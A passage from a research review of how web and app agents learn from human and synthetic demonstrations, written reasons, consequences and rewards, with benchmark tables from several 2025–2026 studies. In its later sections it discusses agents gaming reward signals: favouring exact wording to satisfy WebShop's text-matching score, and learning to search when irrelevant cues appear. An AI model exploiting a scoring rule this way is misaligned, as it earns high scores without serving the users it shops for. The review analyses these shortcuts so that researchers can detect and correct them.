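These experiments measure how well agents perform on new websites, but not why they fail. *Back to Basics* offers the clearest evidence on whether they fail because they can't operate unfamiliar pages. Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) built MiniWeb, a collection of 65 artificial websites, divided its tasks into 37 skills, such as setting a filter or uploading a file, and graded each skill separately.

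The training data came from 52 of the sites. A language model summarised how people had performed each skill, then wrote short programs that performed it in many variations. After another program checked the results, 3,128 trajectories remained, most of them showing a single skill. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to imitate these and tested it on the other 13 sites.

The agent's success rate at single skills on the new sites rose from 55.3% to 80.3%, but its success rate at whole tasks on the same sites hardly changed, from 38.7% to 39.2%. Unfamiliar pages therefore cannot have been the only obstacle. The agent often stopped after one skill, as most of its training examples had. For example, if asked to search for white shades, set a price limit and open the cheapest pair, it might search and then declare the task finished. It had copied where the demonstrations ended and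 did not check whether the request was complete. Preventing the early stop was not enough to fix the problem, so the agent must have had other difficulties in combining skills.

Pham-Dinh and colleagues then divided the work between two copies of the model. An untrained copy, the planner, reads the request and issues one short instruction at a time. The other copy, the executor, carries out each instruction in at most 15 actions. The table shows success rates on whole tasks, including three sets of tasks from outside MiniWeb:

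| Agent | New MiniWeb sites | WebArena-Lite | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, untrained | 38.7% | 27.1% | 45.5% | 17.9% |
| Single model, trained on skills | 39.2% | 20.3% | 32.8% | 8.6% |
| Planner with untrained executor | 45.2% | 30.7% | 59.9% | 21.8% |
| Planner with executor trained on whole tasks | 47.8% | 34.2% | 62.1% | 23.2% |
| Planner with executor trained on skills | 58.1% | 36.4% | 65.5% | 33.9% |

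With the same planner, training the executor on skills added 13 points on the new MiniWeb sites. Some of the failures had therefore come from operating pages poorly, but operating them better helped only once another part of the system kept track of the request. Neither the planner nor the executor had learned a shopper's goal from clicks, since the planner relied on its general training and the executor received a small goal with each instruction. This fits the weaker version of the view that imitation can transfer the goal, in which pretraining supplies the understanding.

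Grading by skill also revealed failures that had little to do with the goal. Ten untrained agents were worst at dragging, for example to set a slider or sign a form. In 72% of those failures, the agent reached the right slider or signature box but went wrong during the movement or just after it. A shopping agent that fails this way on a price slider might seem to have ignored the budget when it actually lacks the skill to set the slider.

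In MiniWeb, a task counts as successful only if the agent follows every stated step, so this measure can be stricter than a test that checks only the result. In one task, an agent had to search for coffee on a map, set the minimum rating to four stars and open a particular café. It opened the right café without setting the rating, so the attempt counts as a failure.

### Skills in written form

In *Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) write skills down instead of training a model on them. They argue that copying clicks is fragile because layouts and page addresses change, while the procedure behind the clicks can stay the same. Their system, BrowserBC, removes mistakes and idle periods from a recording, divides the rest into subtasks, and has a language model describe each one on a "skill card". The card lists the subtask's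 purpose, when it applies, the steps, the signs that it is finished and how to recover from common failures. A card for filling in a form, for instance, includes an instruction to find fields by their labels rather than their position on the screen.

The agent receives the relevant cards in its prompt, and no model is trained on the clicks. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, success on the 258 tasks of WebArena-Hard rose from 60.5% to 81.4%, and on its 56 shopping tasks from 60.7% to 89.3%. On the 152 live-website tasks of ClawBench, success rose from 32.9% to 68.4%. The agent did best when it could depart from the cards, and its success on WebArena-Hard was 77.5% when it had to follow them regardless of what the page showed.

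These are large gains, but they don't show that the skills carry over to new tasks. The WebArena-Hard cards came from demonstrations of the same family of tasks as the test tasks. A ClawBench card could come from a successful demonstration of the test task itself, and the model that wrote the cards could also see the scoring criteria. The results do show that a written procedure can still work after a live page changes. To test it on new websites, the researchers would have to exclude all demonstrations recorded on the test sites, as Mind2Web does.

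It is also unclear how much of the knowledge on the cards came from the recordings. In a test on 30 tasks, two language models wrote cards from the same trajectories. Cards by Sonnet 4.6 raised the success rates of two agents by 24 and 20 points, while cards by Qwen 3.7 Plus helped only slightly. The quality of a card therefore depends heavily on what the model writing it had already learned about websites. The model was also given the instruction for each recorded task. Jiang and colleagues hope to use people's everyday browsing, which has no written instructions, so the model would have to infer each user's purpose from the clicks.

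### Human and synthetic demonstrations

Much of the training data in these experiments came from language models instead of people. Gupta, Wolters and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoWeb*, compared the two sources directly. They collected 2,700 trajectories from people and 2,700 from a language-model agent, using the same instructions, and trained a model on each set. The table shows the success rates, including those on DeepShop, a set of shopping tasks:

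| Source of the trajectories | DeepShop | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19.8% | 35.4% | 9.0% |
| Language-model agent | 24.4% | 53.0% | 16.8% |

The human demonstrations were worse training data in all three tests, though the difference was smallest for shopping. Adding 28,000 human trajectories to 106,000 synthetic ones changed success rates little, from 67.8% to 68.5% on WebVoyager and from 22.0% to 21.4% on Online-Mind2Web.

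Missing goals can't explain the difference, because both groups worked from the same written instructions. Gupta and colleagues suggest that people explore more on unfamiliar sites, so their trajectories contain more detours. In the full collection, human trajectories average 20.8 steps, while a single language-model agent's average 11.4. The agent also had a text description of each page's structure, which may have helped it take a more direct route. The researchers did not test these explanations separately.

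Zisselman and colleagues showed with blindfolded demonstrators that exploration isn't always bad for a clone. But a person on an unfamiliar website may go back because a page was confusing or because the product was wrong. The recording shows the same click in both cases, and a clone that cannot tell them apart may learn to go back unnecessarily.

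## What reasons, consequences and rewards add to the clicks

Researchers have supplemented recorded clicks with written reasons for them, the pages that other clicks lead to, and scores for the agent's own purchases. Each addition has raised success rates, sometimes by a lot. The clicks alone may not have taught the agent everything about the shopper's goal, but the gains may instead come from the agent learning to use the site better.

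### Adding reasons to recorded clicks

*OpenCUA* trains agents to operate desktop software by imitating people. Annotators recorded tasks on their own computers and wrote an instruction for each one. The tasks took 18.6 steps on average. A model fine-tuned directly on about 27,000 of these recordings completed only 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test in which an agent uses working applications and a program checks the result.

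The researchers had already removed one misleading feature from the recordings. A screenshot taken at the moment of a click shows the pointer on the right button, so a model could find the button by looking for the pointer. This is another case of causal confusion, because the pointer isn't on the button when the agent has to choose. The researchers therefore used screenshots from before the pointer began to move.

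Their full method adds a written reason to each step. Claude 3.7 Sonnet compares the screenshots from before and after an action and judges whether the action was correct and useful. If it was, the model describes what changed. If not, it explains the mistake, and the step no longer counts in the training loss. The model then writes a reason for each action, using the task, the earlier actions and its comments on them. It also makes vague task descriptions more precise.

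In the earlier session with the white shades, this method might identify the click on the CALYX product as a mistake and leave it out of the loss, whereas ordinary cloning would train the agent to imitate that click too. The reason given for going back could then be that the product came in the wrong size, but this would still be Claude's guess.

With the full method and a similar number of trajectories, a 7-billion-parameter model completed 18.5% of the OSWorld tasks. Several smaller experiments changed one part of the training at a time:

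| Change in training | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| From short reasons to reasons that reflect on earlier steps | 11.5% | 15.3% |
| From one format of reasoning to a mixture of three | 13.1% | 18.5% |
| From 7,000 trajectories to 27,000 | 9.8% | 18.5% |

The three formats are a brief statement of the action, that statement with a reason, and the statement and reason with a description of the screen. When the finished model gave only the brief statement before acting, its success rate was still 16.9%. Writing out reasons during the test therefore added less than two percentage points, which suggests that the reasons helped mainly during training.

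More data also helped, even though most of the extra trajectories came from Windows and macOS and the test used Ubuntu. The researchers had seen little benefit from adding data when they trained on clicks alone.

The reasons were only one of the changes behind the rise from 4.4% to 18.5%. The full method also gives the model three screenshots of recent history and adds training on general text and on locating buttons. The first row of the table isolates the effect of reflecting on earlier steps, but both conditions in that row include reasons, so it doesn't show the effect of adding reasons to a model trained without them. The researchers suspect that reflection helped the model correct its mistakes, which would be a gain in skill that doesn't require knowing more about the user's goal.

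### Seeing what other clicks lead to

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 1,571 human trajectories from WebShop. Llama-3.1-8B completed none of the test tasks before training and 47.3% after learning to imitate them. The paper then added information about what happens after clicks the shopper did not make.

The researchers illustrate the idea with a shopper who has a $20 budget and clicks on a $15 blue shirt. At the same point, the model might propose clicking on a $30 red shirt. The researchers carry out both clicks in the simulated shop and save the pages that follow. Nobody scores the pages or says which click was better. They use the saved pages in two separate methods.

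In next-page prediction, the model receives the results page and a click, such as the one on the red shirt, and learns to predict what appears next. Its loss is

L = − Σ log p(next page | page, action)

The sum covers 122,954 examples, including both the shoppers' own clicks and the alternatives. The model makes one pass through them, then trains on the human clicks by ordinary cloning. The total number of training updates is the same as for cloning alone.

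In the other method, reflection, the model sees the recorded click, three alternatives and the page each leads to, then explains in writing why the recorded click is better. In the shirt example, the explanation is that the red shirt costs more than $20 and the blue one doesn't. The model then trains to produce this explanation and click on the blue shirt when it sees only the original page. The 6,235 explanations come from sessions that took fewer than 15 steps, because some of the longer ones contained poor choices.

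Both methods improved on cloning for all three models:

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Cloning | 41.8% | 51.6% | 47.3% |
| Next-page prediction, then cloning | 60.2% | 56.2% | 58.6% |
| Cloning with reflection | 52.7% | 62.2% | 58.2% |

With about 200 human sessions, one eighth of the total, the new methods already did better than cloning did with all 1,571. A few extra clicks in the shop therefore gave the agent something that many more human sessions had not given the clone.

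### Why reasons helped in one study and hurt in another

Reasons did not always help. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote explanations of the recorded clicks without seeing the alternatives or their results, training on those explanations cut its success rate from 47.3% to 25.0%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the explanations contained invented facts. For instance, a model that has never opened the red shirt's page might write that the shirt is out of stock.

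Making the ordinary clone reason at length before each action was even worse, reducing its success rate to zero. The clone had learned from clicks without reasons, so long reasoning was unlike anything in its training. Caccia and colleagues found the reverse problem in office software, where a model stopped reasoning after fine-tuning and then failed.

Unlike the unsuccessful experiment, *OpenCUA* used a much stronger model to write the reasons, gave it the screen that followed each action, and excluded steps the model marked as wrong. Any of these differences could explain why its reasons helped. The simulated shoppers described earlier also improved with reasons that Claude had written from the page and the click, which suggests that a strong model may be enough for some purposes. Neither study varied the model writing the reasons while keeping the evidence the same, so their results don't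 show how much the model and the evidence each matter.

Seeing the consequences does not guarantee a correct reason either. In one WebShop task, the request was for blue wireless Bluetooth headphones under $130, and the shopper chose "non-ears blue" over "blue with ears". The generated explanation was that the version with ears "may not be the desired style", but there was nothing about ears in the request. The shopper may have cared about them or may have found both options acceptable. An agent trained on this explanation could learn a preference that the shopper never expressed.

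### Knowledge of the goal or of the site

Next-page prediction probably teaches the model about the site. Its targets are short summaries, averaging 345 characters, and much of their content describes the kind of page and its controls. One describes a product page with colour and size options, reviews and a "Buy Now" button. Another describes the page after a purchase, including the presence of a score but not its value. The method therefore raised success by 11 points for Llama-3.1-8B without giving the model any information about whether a purchase was right.

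Reflection is more likely than next-page prediction to teach the goal, because its explanations compare products with the request. But it did clearly better for only one of the three models, which suggests that teaching the goal isn't its main benefit. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since reflection used about one twentieth as many examples. Still, the results fit the idea that models learn to understand requests in pretraining and to operate the shop in later training.

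Zhang and colleagues also tested their models outside the training domain, though not on WebShop. On unfamiliar household tasks in a text-based game, Llama-3.1-8B's success rate was 63.3% after cloning, 78.1% with next-state prediction and 72.7% with reflection. The gains over cloning were only two or three points when the model searched for documents to answer sets of questions from outside its training data.

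A test of software tools bears more directly on incomplete shopping requests. Some of its tasks leave out a necessary detail, and the agent should ask for it instead of guessing. The success rates on these tasks were:

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 6.7% | 9.3% | 10.7% |
| Next-state prediction, then cloning | 12.0% | 14.7% | 10.7% |
| Cloning with reflection | 14.7% | 10.0% | 6.7% |

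Neither method helped consistently, and all the success rates were low. This makes sense if the methods mainly teach agents what actions do, because an agent can't learn details that only the user knows by practicing with a tool.

### Using the next screen as a hint

*The Next Screenshot Knows* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies the value of consequences for agents that operate phone apps. It points out that the reason for an action is often visible only afterwards. For example, someone who wants to turn on a setting called Soft Wrap can't tell from the screen whether it is in the Edit menu or the View menu. Once the right menu opens, the reason for the click is obvious.

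The method, gated hindsight distillation, uses two copies of the same model. The student receives the task, the history and the current screen, and writes its reasoning and an action. The teacher is also given the next screenshot from the recording, along with the student's answer, and produces its own probabilities for each word of that answer. If the student chose the wrong action and the teacher's most probable words give the recorded one, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Otherwise training ignores the teacher's probabilities, because either the student was already right or the teacher was also wrong. After training, the student runs without the teacher or the next screenshot.

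The researchers combined this with reinforcement learning that rewarded the student for matching the recorded action. The reward therefore still measured imitation, not whether the whole task succeeded. The table shows task success for Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Training | AndroidWorld | AndroidLab |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 59.1% | 39.1% |
| Cloning, then rewards for matching | 61.4% | 37.4% |
| The same with hints from the next screenshot | 66.5% | 54.1% |

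The teacher's advantage came mainly from seeing the next screenshot, which shows the consequence of the recorded action. When Li and colleagues showed the teacher the recorded action instead, success on AndroidWorld was 58.6%, slightly below the clone's. Adding the recorded reasoning raised success to 60.3%, and adding the next screenshot as well raised it to 64.7%, still below the result with the screenshot alone. The researchers suggest that a teacher shown the recorded action can copy it even when that step was pointless.

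These gains again seem to come from knowledge of the apps. The largest was in a budgeting app, where success in one run rose from 27% to 60%, while success in a calendar app fell from 50% to 43%. In a shop, the next page could explain why the shopper opened the Milin shades by showing that they come in the right size, but it could not show that a shopper rejected a lamp because of a sofa at home.

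### Rewards for the right purchase

A reward for the right purchase supplies information about the goal that the cloning loss lacks. In the earlier example of 100 sessions, "click the first listing" and "click the match" each predicted 95 clicks, so cloning gave no basis for choosing between them. If each right purchase earns one point, the first rule scores 90 and the second scores 100. The scores differ because the match was not first in ten of the sessions. If it had always been first, both rules would have scored 100.

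Zhang and colleagues trained their WebShop agents further by reinforcement learning, using the same settings from each starting point. The table shows success rates before and after:

| Starting point | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.0% → 3.9% | 0.8% → 64.8% | 0.0% → 0.8% |
| Cloning | 41.8% → 82.0% | 51.6% → 84.4% | 47.3% → 80.5% |
| Next-page prediction, then cloning | 60.2% → 92.2% | 56.2% → 91.4% | 58.6% → 91.4% |
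| Cloning with reflection | 52.7% → 89.8% | 62.2% → 89.8% | 58.2% → 89.8% |

Rewards added 33 to 40 points to the clones' scores, far more than either way of using consequences, so the clones still had much to learn after imitating human clicks. Imitation was still a valuable start. Without it, the two Llama models hardly improved, probably because they almost never bought the right product and so had few successes to learn from. Qwen2.5-7B did learn from rewards without demonstrations, reaching 64.8%, more than with cloning alone.

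Agents trained to predict the next page also kept their advantage after reinforcement learning, scoring 7 to 11 points higher than the ordinary clones. An agent that can already predict how the shop responds may try more useful sequences of clicks, so more of its attempts succeed and are reinforced.

In the original WebShop study, by contrast, reinforcement learning with partial credit barely changed the clone's success rate. The newer agents use much stronger language models, and Zhang and colleagues adopted the test settings of a later study, so the old and new figures may not be directly comparable.

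An agent trained on WebShop's score may also learn to favour exact wording, because the scoring program relies largely on matching text. Zhang and colleagues used this score for both training and testing, so such an agent would do well on the test without serving a real shopper any better.

### What failed sessions can teach

Researchers often use the purchase score to keep only successful demonstrations. *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (Lan, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows a drawback of this filtering. The demonstrators were language models, including GPT-4, which succeeded in only about 35% of the WebShop training tasks. Llama-3-8B first imitated the successful sessions, then repeatedly attempted the tasks and trained on its own successes. About half of the tasks that GPT-4 had failed remained unsolved.

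The agent often failed because it didn't turn the page or go back to the search. In one example, the request is for a white T-shirt under $40, and the first page lists shirts for $90, $60 and $70. A $30 shirt appears after clicking "next", but the agent tended to pick one of the unsuitable shirts on the first page. Successful demonstrations mostly come from easy tasks, which seldom require a second page. Keeping only those demonstrations can therefore strengthen the surface pattern of choosing from the first page, even though they all end with the right purchase.

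GPT-4 often did turn the page in sessions that later failed for another reason. To recover these useful actions, Lan and colleagues let the agent take over at several points in each failed session. Suppose the agent fails from the start, succeeds if it takes over after three actions, fails after six and succeeds after nine. The first three actions and the last three seem to have helped, while the middle three seem to have done harm. The method trains the agent on the helpful actions, followed by its own successful completion, and leaves out the harmful ones. The last three actions are especially useful because they show how to recover from a mistake. A lucky attempt could make the actions before it look more helpful than they were.

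The new method succeeded in 62% of WebShop tasks, compared with 53.6% for training only on whole successful sessions and 35.6% for GPT-4 itself. The agent learned by imitation throughout, but the purchase score determined which actions it imitated. The method would be difficult to use with organic sessions, because nobody knows which purchases were right and researchers can't restore a live shop to its state midway through an old session.

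### Lessons that the agent outgrows

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE*, combine rewards with written lessons. Their agent makes eight attempts at each task. In four of them it can read a lesson from earlier attempts, for example a reminder to check the size before buying. The value of the lesson is the difference in success:

gain = success rate with the lesson − success rate without it

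If three of four attempts succeed with the lesson and one of four succeeds without it, the gain is 0.5. Training then moves the agent's probabilities without the lesson towards its probabilities with the lesson, so that it can eventually act without being given the lesson. If the gain is zero or negative, training leaves out the attempts that used the lesson. The method writes new lessons by comparing successes with failures and deletes lessons that no longer help.

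With Qwen2.5-7B, this method succeeded in 82.6% of WebShop tasks, compared with 70.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 77.1% for the best rival method that also reused experience. In a household game that Xie and colleagues used for further experiments, the lessons, like explanations of clicks, helped only when they were checked. Without the check, success fell from 90.4% to 72.3%, below the 82.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning with no lessons. Lessons that had helped early in training became harmful as the agent improved.

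Llama-3.2-3B trained with next-page prediction, cloning and rewards has the highest success rate of the WebShop agents discussed so far, at 92.2%. All the agents above 70% learned from scores for their own purchases. None of the agents that learned only from demonstrations came close to 92.2%, even with reasons or consequences added.

A live shop provides no such score, and practising there would mean placing thousands of orders. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the site with a language model. The model takes in the task, the session so far and the agent's latest action, then generates the next page and, at the end, a score for success. Where ordinary reinforcement learning was also possible, agents trained entirely in the simulation performed about as well as agents trained that way. But the simulator scores success from the written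 task, so it can't penalise the agent for buying an itchy shirt if the request didn't mention the fabric.

### When rewards teach the wrong cue

Agents can also learn surface patterns from rewards. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. The agent could search the web or run Python code, and was rewarded for a correct final answer. The factual questions generally called for a search and the mathematics problems for code. In each experiment, they added an irrelevant cue to one group, such as a line naming a web index as the question's source.

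After training with the web-index line on the factual questions, the agent received the same mathematics problems with and without the line. It searched the web on 40.1% of school-level problems with the line and 0.9% without it. On a harder set, the rates were 22.6% and 2.7%. The agent had learned to search partly in response to the line, although the line had nothing to do with whether a search would help.

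The reward did little to prevent unnecessary searches because an agent can ignore the results and still solve the problem. Similarly, a shopping agent that always opens the first listing before looking for the right product could earn the full reward.

Adding code-related cues, such as the header of a Python notebook, to the mathematics problems did not have a similar effect. During training, the agent's accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but hardly changed on mathematics. The researchers suggest that the agent associates a cue with a tool only once it has learned to use the tool well. When they swapped the cues and put the code-related ones on factual questions, unnecessary searches rose by at most 3.5 points, so the cue's meaning also seems to matter.

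They then varied how reliably a cue went with factual questions. This time the cue was an instruction to put the final answer between tags:

| Share of training questions with the cue that were factual | Extra searches on harder problems, in points | Extra searches on school-level problems, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
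| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect was clear at 80% and almost absent at 70%. Each figure comes from a single training run of only 30 steps, and Yang and colleagues leave open whether other cues would have the same threshold. An agent trained on rewards wouldn't necessarily learn to rely on position in the 100-session example, even though the match comes first 90% of the time. But the result suggests that a few counterexamples may not stop an agent from learning a shortcut. In the CoinRun experiment described earlier, moving the coin in only 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem, so the number needed probably varies by task.

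The remedy was to judge the tool calls as well as the answer. A second language model decided whether each call was necessary, and the agent's reward became

reward = score for the answer − 0.5 × number of unnecessary calls

This reduced the effect of every search cue to 0.3 points or less without lowering accuracy on the mathematics problems. But those problems never required a search, so they can't show whether the penalty also discouraged useful searches. A similar judge for shopping could penalise an agent for opening a $30 shirt when the limit is $20. It would have to allow for clicks that look wasteful but provide information, such as opening a product to check whether it comes in the right size.
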